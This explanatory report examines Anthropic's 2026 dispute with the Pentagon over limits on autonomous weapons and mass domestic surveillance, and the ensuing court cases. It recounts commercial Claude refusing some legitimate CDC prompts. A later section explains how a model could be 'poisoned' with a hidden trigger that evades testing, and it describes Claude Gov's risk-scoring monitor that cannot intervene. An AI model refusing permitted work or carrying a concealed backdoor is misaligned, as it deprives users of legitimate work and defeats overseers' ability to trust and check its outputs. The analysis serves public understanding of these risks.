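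### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon said it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions and that its existing policies already covered the matter. In June an official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, whatever the software does.

The official's description is stricter than the directive, which sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets, but it may match current practice. Just Security read the directive in July and concluded that the military did not then appear to authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapons. It found no reports that the military had authorized them, but also no direct denial from the Pentagon. It also noted projects that could eventually produce such weapons, such as Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous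 armed jet skis.

If the Pentagon had no such plans, Anthropic's limit would have hindered it little in the near term. Amodei made that argument, writing that to his knowledge neither exception had slowed the military's use of Claude. But an official could use the same point to ask why a company needs to forbid something that nobody intends to do.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy, not a law, and that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it without asking Congress. A contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would permit a weapon that broke the directive as long as it broke no law. Trump ordered the directive rewritten little more than three months after the talks collapsed, so Anthropic had some reason not to rely on it.

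### Whether a human's approval is enough

Another criticism is that Anthropic drew its line in the wrong place, because an officer who hurriedly approves a model's list of targets may contribute very little. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers were presumably working at once, so we can't tell how long each target was reviewed, but together they had to approve targets at that pace. Human approval also did not prevent the mistaken strike on an Iranian girls' school, which reportedly resulted from outdated data.

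An officer's approval can also become outdated before the weapons reach their target. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The attack is semi-autonomous under the directive because the operator selected the formation, but neither the directive nor Anthropic's limit makes clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

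CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. The current directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that just recommends targets can fall outside it. The change would bring much of Claude's military work under review, including uses that Anthropic was willing to allow.

The criticism is a good reason to supervise target recommendations more closely, but a weaker reason to drop the limit on fully autonomous weapons, because even a hurried officer can sometimes notice that a target looks wrong. The limit preserves the officer's chance to catch such a mistake, but does not ensure that the officer has the time or information to do so.

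### The argument from rivals

Some American officials worry more about facing an enemy that has autonomous weapons when the United States does not than about the weapons being unreliable. A Congressional Research Service primer (2026) reports that military leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia may have done so already. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, an exploding drone that can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut off radio control. Jamming is the best practical reason for such weapons, because a drone that needs a human's permission to attack can't do so once it loses contact.

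The Pentagon is reorganizing to field many more unmanned weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. A November 30 memo set a deadline of October 1, 2027, for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Despite its name, the command covers drones and robots in general, many of which have human pilots or supervisors, so its creation does not show that the Pentagon has decided to let machines choose whom to kill.

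Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical. How long the United States can safely wait for them remains in dispute. Russian drones that choose their own targets would not make Claude more accurate, and an unreliable American drone might attack American troops, as Gallego fears. But if a rival's weapons worked well enough to win battles, waiting for better American ones would also lead to deaths. Anthropic's answer was joint research, which would have helped only if the results came in time.

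An agreement with rivals could ease the pressure. In November 2026, American officials said they had reached an understanding with China. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

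Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Neither government included that commitment in a written statement after the talks. Taken at face value, it resembles the limit that Anthropic had refused to drop in February and goes further than Directive 3000.09, which allows a weapon to select its own targets once a human has activated it. But "involved" could mean only switching the weapon on, in which case the commitment would rule out very little.

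## Why did Anthropic refuse to allow mass domestic surveillance?

Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because AI is already so good at it, whereas it objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because AI was not yet good enough to control them. Government agencies can buy, without a warrant, records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they know. Anthropic argued that a model can join those records into a profile of almost anyone, which lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the rules. Technical progress makes this problem worse, so better models would not remove the objection.

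### The principle in Amodei's January essay

Amodei set out the principle in the essay he published in January 2026, during the talks with the Pentagon. As The Decoder summarized it, he wanted democracies to use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He discussed four technologies an autocracy could use to oppress its citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers on strategy. He completely ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own population, but not autonomous weapons.

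This principle helps explain why Anthropic restricted only domestic surveillance. A government that can profile its own voters, journalists and opposition politicians can use the profiles to stay in power. Phone records reveal just as much about someone in Paris as about someone in Ohio, though, and people outside the United States have less reason to be satisfied with the distinction.

Amodei's account of the law changed slightly between January and February. In his January essay, he acknowledged that mass surveillance was already illegal under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, but warned that AI could create situations existing laws were not designed for. On February 26, he wrote for Anthropic that if such surveillance was legal, it was "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The statements are compatible if he was referring to familiar methods in January,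 such as tapping everyone's phone, and to the analysis of purchased data in February. Still, the Pentagon's main reply to Anthropic is close to what Amodei had conceded in January.

Anthropic also had a narrower argument about Claude's reliability. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed that using Claude for mass surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an investigator might ask Claude to trace a foreign spy's contacts and also receive files on the contacts' families. Better models could fix that problem without weakening the main argument.

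### How separate records become a profile

Brokers collect personal data from advertising marketplaces, repackage it and sell it. Their customers include the Defense Department, according to Bang and Gallagher in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*.

A single record reveals little, such as that an unnamed phone was outside an office building at 10:40 on a Tuesday. But a month of such records shows where the phone is at night and during working hours. Few people share both a home and a workplace, so the owner is no longer anonymous. Browsing records may then show that she has been reading about a rare illness, and the movements of other phones may show whom she meets.

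Intelligence agencies combined data in this way long before large language models existed. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how agencies used platforms such as Palantir's Gotham to work out people's routines and associates. Those tools usually linked datasets through a shared detail, such as a name or phone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories.

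A language model can skip much of that preparation. It can read reports, transcripts and social media posts as they are, and sometimes identify who wrote an anonymous text from its content and style. In studies that Just Security cites, models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

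An analyst can also start with a characteristic and look for everyone who has it. Models can infer political views from writing that never states them, so an official could ask which people in a dataset are likely to attend a protest against immigration raids. With older tools, someone would have had to decide in advance which data suggested that a person would attend.

David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be "computationally impractical". This somewhat overstates the change. Computers could already match enormous databases, but they could not interpret the results, so agencies had to pay people to do it.

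### A worked example

During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a domestic intelligence program that watched civil rights groups, antiwar demonstrators and women's liberation groups. It used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or roughly 67 per agent. The Army could not have watched the whole country with that many agents.

Suppose an agency has bought a month of location, browsing and purchase records for a city of one million adults, and wants a one-page profile of each adult. The numbers below are invented to show the scale. They are based on an analyst who costs $60 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year, and a model that costs 50 cents per run.

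| | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per profile | 5 hours | 2 minutes |
| Working at once | 1,500 people | 1,000 copies |
| Time for one million profiles | 20 months | 33 hours |
| Cost of one million profiles | $300 million | $500,000 |

Profiling all of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would take the same analysts 450 years and cost $81 billion. The model would cost $135 million, and 10,000 copies could finish in less than six weeks. Analysts with good software would work faster than the table shows. If software cut their time to half an hour per profile, profiling the city would cost $30 million, still 60 times as much as using the model.

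The profiles would contain mistakes, and profiling more people would produce more of them. Suppose 100 people in the city are planning violence, and the model finds all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, which is about 10,000 innocent people. About 99 of every 100 people it flags would be innocent. Checking everyone flagged, at five hours each, would occupy 25 analysts for a year, so a busy agency would be tempted to trust the model instead.

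Just Security warns that analysts may do this, particularly if they expect more blame for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one. It cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20 to 60 percent. Newer models may estimate this more accurately. But an innocent person whom a model flags could end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

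### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches for evidence of a crime. To get one, investigators must show a judge good reason to expect evidence in a particular place. An action usually counts as a "search" if it invades a reasonable expectation of privacy.

In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in records they voluntarily give to a business, such as canceled checks or the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Applied strictly, it would leave most of what a smartphone records without constitutional protection, because the data passes through a company's computers.

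The court declined to go that far in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Police had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The court held that this was a search, partly because following someone for a long time before the digital age was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody had recorded all their movements. Anthropic similarly argues that a practice that was harmless when it required many analysts may become harmful when AI makes it nearly free.

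The US Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026, four months after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained data from Google about phones near the scene. Google's records typically located a phone 720 times a day, to within about 20 meters, compared with 101 times a day for the cell tower records in *Carpenter*. The court rejected the government's argument that two hours of such data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that access to everyone's past movements gives the government a "virtual panopticon", a reference to a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate.

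Neither decision settles whether the government may buy the same information. Federal agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies when they compel a company to hand over records, but not when they buy commercially available records. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, *Chatrie* "tells us nothing" about such purchases.

The wording of *Chatrie* could support either side on whether buying location records counts as a search. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the records, which suggests compulsion, but also that they conducted a search when they "acquired" them, which could include a purchase. Her concern about the panopticon would apply equally to purchased data. But the court did not decide that question, and Don Bell of the Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to outlaw such purchases. Congress has considered doing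 so but has not passed a law.

### What the military buys, and under what rules

The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much. Just Security collected several reports of large purchases. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, as well as from apps with millions of American users. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history and the contents of their messages.

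Military intelligence units work mainly under Executive Order 12333 and the procedures that implement it, which let them collect information for defense-related foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including information on foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers. The collection must therefore have a foreign purpose, but an American's connection to a foreign group can provide one. Just Security argues that the Trump administration has made such connections easier to claim by designating foreign activist groups as terrorist organizations. An American organization with even a distant tie to one of these groups could become a subject of foreign intelligence.

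A 2024 government framework adds protections for "sensitive" commercial data. Each agency decides which data is sensitive, for example by judging whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans. The framework does not specify that location data is sensitive, although the Supreme Court has twice held that the government conducts a search when it obtains such data from a company. Agencies also choose which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access or deleting Americans' details.

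Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI did little to fill the gap. It requires uses of AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how, and it leaves detailed safeguards to a policy due in September. It also replaced a Biden-era memorandum that Just Security had considered an important step but too reliant on agencies to police themselves.

### Section 702 and its lapse

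The government also obtains Americans' data through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Goitein (2026) explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, that Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad and obtain their communications without an individual court order. American phone, email and cloud companies must hand over the communications. If an American writes to one of the targets, the agencies get that message too, and they can later search the collection for the American's communications without a warrant.

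According to a companion article in Just Security, the government does not consider Section 702 collection mass domestic surveillance because its targets are not Americans. The article objects that the agencies still collect enormous numbers of Americans' messages, and that language models would let them extract much more from them. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) treats Section 702 and commercial data purchases as two parts of one problem, since both let the government apply AI to Americans' information that it obtained without a warrant.

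Supporters emphasize the program's value and its rules. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, by two former officials, calls the program historically "indispensable" but urges Congress to examine how agencies use AI with it. The Senate Republican leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* cites a Justice Department estimate that officials complied with the search rules at least 98.6 percent of the time. That is evidence against widespread rule-breaking, but critics mainly object that the rules do not require a warrant.

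Congress has not agreed on a long-term renewal. In April 2026 it passed a six-week extension, with a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Trump signed it on April 30, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law* (2026). The law lapsed on June 12.

Collection has continued anyway. The court that oversees the program approves it for a year at a time, and its latest approval lasts until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The Congressional Research Service says the government will lose its authority to run the program after that date.

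In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing over whether to attach it to the annual defense bill and whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. In *EFF to Congress*, Guariglia (2026) objected to putting such an important question into a bill that Congress has to pass. Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

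A contract for "all lawful uses" would change automatically with each of these decisions. If Section 702 collection ended in March, the Pentagon could no longer use an AI model for it. If Congress gave the agencies wider powers, the contract would permit more uses without the supplier having to agree again.

### Where lawful uses and Anthropic's limit diverge

The table shows how the law and Anthropic's surveillance limit apply to five large-scale uses of Claude. The answers about Anthropic's limit are inferences from the company's public statements and reports of the talks.

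| Use | Lawful in late 2026? | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making a phone company hand over all its customers' movements without a warrant, then analyzing them | No | Forbids it |
| Profiling everyone in an American city from purchased location and browsing records | Yes, according to the government, but the Supreme Court has not ruled | Forbids it |
| Sorting millions of Americans by political views inferred from their public posts | Probably, though officials may not punish people for their views | Forbids it |
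| Searching Section 702 material for messages of particular Americans | Yes, within the search rules | Probably allows it |
| Analyzing the communications of foreigners abroad | Yes | Allows it |

"All lawful uses" and Anthropic's limit lead to different results in the second and third rows. The Pentagon would gain the most from AI in these cases because the information is available in bulk and no judge has to approve its use. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) similarly says that the Pentagon's clause would give it sweeping discretion because federal law sets few limits on commercial data.

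The parties disagree least about the last row. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that even mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries is legal, and Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

### The argument over bulk commercial data

According to several news reports, the final disagreement was over this issue. The Decoder, drawing on The Atlantic's reporting, wrote that Anthropic learned on the morning of February 27 that Hegseth's team would make an important concession by removing phrases such as "as appropriate", which had qualified the Pentagon's promises in earlier drafts.

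That afternoon the company learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans. According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, this could include people's questions to chatbots, Google searches, GPS movements and credit card transactions. Anthropic's leaders refused, and the deal collapsed.

People briefed on the talks gave The New York Times a similar account. They said that Michael, on a call with Anthropic executives, asked for permission to collect and analyze unclassified commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Michael asked to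 speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, and the executives turned him down. Hegseth ended the talks soon afterward.

If this account is right, Anthropic's objection was narrower than its public language about mass surveillance suggested. It accepted work on data collected under Section 702, which includes many Americans' private messages, but refused work on data that anyone with enough money can buy. One possible reason is that a court supervises the Section 702 program and its targets are foreigners, while no court reviews purchases from data brokers, and the purchased data can describe almost everyone in the country. Critics of Section 702 would reply that a private message is usually more sensitive than a record of where someone bought lunch.

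*Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* (Çıtak, 2026) also reported that negotiations broke down over the bulk-data clause from Amodei's leaked memo. These accounts agree, but people close to Anthropic could have supplied all of them, and the Pentagon has not published its draft. It is likely, but not certain, that bulk commercial data was the last point in dispute.

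### The Pentagon's reply

Michael answered that existing law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, so a contract did not need to forbid it. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to conduct such surveillance.

The legal half of this reply is correct for some methods of surveillance. The government may not tap everyone's phone, and after *Chatrie* it generally needs a warrant to make a company hand over even two hours of someone's location history. But the legal claim is not correct for purchased data, at least as the government interprets the law. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its large-scale data purchases as mass domestic surveillance. Under that definition, an official can truthfully say that mass surveillance is illegal while an agency buys location data on millions of Americans. The same ambiguity affects assurances from other companies,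 such as OpenAI's statement that its Pentagon deal bans mass domestic surveillance.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the reported dispute on February 27. If the Pentagon had believed that analyzing bulk data on Americans was illegal, it would have lost nothing by promising not to do it with Claude. Its refusal suggests that it considered some of this analysis both lawful and useful. The intended use could have been legitimate. Counterintelligence officers might want to look for foreign agents among phones that regularly appear near military bases, which would require processing data about many innocent Americans. A broad ban on bulk analysis could have stopped that work too.

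There is no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude to profile Americans on a large scale. Just Security, one of the Pentagon's sharper critics on this subject, writes that the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice have so far led the administration's efforts against its domestic opponents. But it also cites the Army's surveillance during the Vietnam War, which the Army justified by claiming a foreign intelligence purpose, and Trump's deployment of more than 8,000 troops to American cities in 2025. Any statement the Pentagon makes about its current intentions would not bind later officials.

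Using these tools domestically would require little new technology. The Brennan Center describes how Maven, the Palantir platform that included Claude, searched data from satellites, drones, social media and data brokers to find people and objects of interest during the campaign against Iran. Anthropic did not object to such work abroad, but much the same software could search records of people in the United States if an analyst loaded them.

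## Could Anthropic enforce the limits inside military systems?

If Pentagon analysts had asked Claude to search Americans' records in a classified system, Anthropic could not have seen or blocked the request. The company shaped Claude's behavior before delivery, but afterwards it relied on the Pentagon and its contractors to follow the usage policy. The Pentagon still justified the supply chain designation partly by saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude. The Pentagon's explanation of how Anthropic could do this changed during the lawsuits.

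### Training, monitoring and the contract

The word "safeguard" can refer to behavior that Anthropic trains into Claude, to software that monitors requests, or to the terms customers accept.

Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds, and it can teach a model to refuse some requests. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the court that these principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Because the weights hold the results of this training, it remains in effect wherever the model runs.

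The software that monitors Claude is separate from the model. In the commercial version, it checks activity in real time and can sometimes intervene when it detects something Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the answer.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically.

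| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some requests | Also has trained safeguards, but refuses less government work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Contract | Full usage policy | Looser policy that kept the two limits |

Suppose an official asks Claude Gov to profile everyone in an American city from purchased location records. Claude might refuse if Anthropic trained it on the same privacy principles as the commercial model, or it might comply. The monitor might give the request a high score, but Claude could still answer. The request would break the usage policy, but Anthropic would find out only if someone told the company. It could then presumably complain to the partner whose platform carried Claude, go to court or decline to supply another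 model.

Training would be even less useful for enforcing the weapons limit. Claude might receive an aerial image and a question about which vehicles are tanks. It may not be able to tell from the request whether an officer will check its answer or a drone will automatically fire on the vehicles Claude identifies. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse all such requests, Claude would also refuse the target analysis that Anthropic was willing to allow.

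### How Claude reached a classified system

Much of the public evidence about Claude Gov's deployment comes from a declaration to the California court by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy works for one of the parties, but the government did not rebut this evidence and used the declaration's description of the testing in its own argument.

Anthropic trains a version of Claude and provides it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Outside cloud providers and the Pentagon then test its security and behavior. The evaluators give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The model goes into operational use only after the government approves it.

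From then on the model is fixed. Answering questions does not alter its weights, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot send a small update, as a company might to fix a bug in ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the replacement goes through the same testing and approval.

The Pentagon can give Anthropic's staff access to a model after it is deployed. Michael said in a declaration to the Washington court that engineers with security clearances might have such access. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could grant it, and that the engineers would work for the Pentagon under its supervision. An engineer could in theory abuse that access, as could anyone else who works on a classified system, but Anthropic could not gain access without the Pentagon's permission.

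Anthropic's assurances apply to "existing arrangements" in classified systems and depend on the Pentagon and its contractors running the model on systems that Anthropic cannot reach. If Anthropic instead hosted a model and let the Pentagon connect to it, the company could presumably monitor requests or cut off the service.

### From remote shutdown to a tampered update

Michael wrote in the March 2 memorandum that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also described a danger of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On March 17 he told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before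 or during an operation.

Lin found no explanation in the Pentagon's records of how Anthropic could do this to a model it could not access. The claim about drift has the same problem, because Anthropic cannot add data to a deployed model. A fixed model becomes outdated because its training data contains nothing about later events, but this happens to every company's models, and the usual remedy is to install a newer one.

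The government soon narrowed its argument in California. Michael's next declaration there, on March 24, discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. The government later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The government now feared that the company would deliver an updated model it had "poisoned", meaning deliberately trained to malfunction. In the Washington case, Michael still described ways the company could affect Claude after delivery, in a declaration that Anthropic answered in April.

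Lin treated the change as one sign that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext. But the narrower claim was not entirely new. Michael had written in his memorandum, which Anthropic's brief quotes, that the company might alter Claude "in advance" of operations as well as during them. The government kept this narrower claim, which was harder to disprove, after dropping the part of his theory that the evidence contradicted.

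A poisoned update is technically possible. For example, a company could train a model to identify missile launchers accurately in most reports but miss them whenever a report mentions a particular country. Any AI supplier could attempt this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin added that many suppliers of ordinary military software could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

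The Pentagon therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic more than its competitors. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly tampered with Claude. It also quoted the government's statement that the measures "would not have occurred" if the company had agreed to all lawful uses. Such an agreement would not have made tampering technically harder, so the statement suggests that sabotage was not the Pentagon's main worry.

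One could reply that a company that objects to a use on principle has more reason than its competitors to train its next model to refuse it. Anthropic already trains its models to refuse some other dangerous tasks. But a refusal that Anthropic announces and defends is very different from a hidden defect and much easier to find.

### What testing can rule out

If the next Claude Gov refused to select targets without human approval, the Pentagon could probably discover this in a realistic exercise. The Pentagon could then reject the new model and keep using the old one. That would delay an upgrade, but it would not make Claude fail in the middle of an operation.

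Testing can also find ordinary weaknesses, such as a tendency to mistake buses for military trucks, if the tests include enough of the right images. Evaluators can repeat the tests on each new version and look for changes. Lin noted that the Pentagon's records did not discuss this testing or explain why it would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases.

Even a perfect test score leaves uncertainty. Suppose evaluators choose 10,000 prompts at random from the kind of work Claude will do and find no serious errors. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If Claude handled a million similar requests, it could still make almost 300 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that the real work resembles the tests, which is doubtful in war.

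A deliberately hidden defect is harder to find, because whoever designs it can choose a trigger the evaluators are unlikely to try. For example, a code of eight letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take almost 90 years. Evaluators also cannot read the model's weights to find out what it will do, the way they might read ordinary source code.

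However, a secret code would be of little use to Anthropic in a classified system, because Anthropic could not send it to the model. The trigger would have to be something that appears in the military's ordinary work, such as the name of a weapon or a foreign city. Evaluators could test many of the most likely triggers, but not every combination of words, images and circumstances. Good test results therefore make sabotage by any supplier less likely but don't rule it out.

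Two of the three judges in Washington worried that even an honest supplier's model might behave unexpectedly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas said at the May hearing that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". A fixed model can give a surprising answer to an unfamiliar request. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to limit what it entrusts to AI, but other companies' models are equally opaque, so switching to one of them would not solve the problem.

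### The refused requests at the CDC

The Pentagon had an example of Claude blocking government work, though not in a military system. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Lin did not describe the prompts, but they may have concerned dangerous microbes, since Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons and public health researchers ask about some of the same organisms.

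Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. One email between Amodei and Michael described the problem as "almost resolved". Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the restrictions maliciously or negligently, or was unhappy with the solution.

The incident shows that a safeguard meant for the public can unintentionally stop legitimate government work. A military unit under attack may not be able to wait for a supplier to fix such a problem. Still, the CDC was using a product that Anthropic had not adapted for national security work. Anthropic made Claude Gov partly to avoid such refusals, and the Pentagon tested it before use. Users could also see the refusals in this incident, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic would secretly make Claude give wrong answers.

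### Whether both courts' accounts can be true

The two courts described Anthropic's technical power very differently. Lin emphasized that the company could not access a deployed model or technically enforce its usage policy. The D.C. Circuit emphasized that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these restrictions had stopped tasks requested by government users "on more than one occasion". One of those occasions was probably when Claude refused prompts from the CDC.

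Both descriptions can be accurate because they mostly concern different stages. Before delivery, Anthropic decides how to train Claude and can make it refuse a task, but afterwards the company cannot add or remove refusals or see whether Claude has refused anything. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment".

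The D.C. Circuit thought the distinction mattered less because the Pentagon would keep needing new versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer at the hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". In the September opinion, he wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon could refuse a replacement it disliked but would then fall behind any enemy using newer models.

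This fairly answers the claim that Anthropic has no influence over the Pentagon's use of Claude, since each new version gives the company another chance to decide what Claude will do. But the training described by the D.C. Circuit does not show that Anthropic had built the two limits into Claude Gov. Kaplan's principle of respecting privacy overlaps with the surveillance limit, but a ban on making biological weapons relates to neither. Anthropic's ability to train Claude to refuse some tasks does not contradict Lin's finding that the company could not technically enforce the usage policy.

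The courts disagreed more sharply about how Anthropic was likely to use its power over new versions of Claude. Lin saw no concrete reason to expect sabotage. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under Section 4713, so even a well-meant restriction could count as manipulation.

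The D.C. Circuit also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. An objection from Anthropic could make officials wonder whether the company would train the next version of Claude to refuse similar work, even though the objection could not have changed the copy already in use.

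## Did the limits give Anthropic a say in military operations?

As written, the two limits gave Anthropic no part in deciding whether, when or whom to strike. They did restrict what a commander could use Claude for, and someone had to interpret them, possibly in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon says Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". Its best evidence is a proposal Anthropic allegedly made in December 2025 that would have required the Pentagon to call the company for permission to go beyond a limit.

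### Anthropic's position

Amodei stated the company's position most clearly on March 5, 2026, the day after the designation letter arrived. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that no private company should be "involved in operational decision-making", which he called the military's role. Operational decisions concern particular missions, such as whether to bomb a certain bridge. Anthropic's only concerns, he wrote, were its two exceptions, which "relate to high-level usage areas". On this view, Anthropic may refuse to supply Claude for a whole kind of work, but it should not judge individual missions in which the military uses Claude for other work.

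Amodei had taken the same position before the lawsuit. In a January 15 email to Michael, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that Anthropic made its proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. On February 26 he wrote publicly that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The January email is better evidence because he wrote it privately, weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum. Still, anyone negotiating with a large customer has a reason to sound deferential.

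In its California complaint, Anthropic again described the limits as restrictions on two uses of a product. *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a passage in which the company says it had modified its restrictions for the Pentagon "in recognition of the Department's unique missions". Anthropic attached Hegseth's post about veto power to the petition that opened the Washington case. In its April brief, it answered the charge by citing evidence that it had never used its policy to "exert authority, control, or command" over a customer. It added that it could not veto a use because it has no access to deployed models.

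The company's conduct in early March fits this position. Amodei promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. He explained that American forces were in the middle of "major combat operations", which would have given a company that wanted control over operations a lot of leverage. Trump had threatened legal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful, so the promise was not entirely voluntary, but Amodei had offered similar help before the threat.

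### The Pentagon's accusation

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it, according to Heck's undisputed account. Three days later, he wrote on X that seizing veto power was Anthropic's "true objective".

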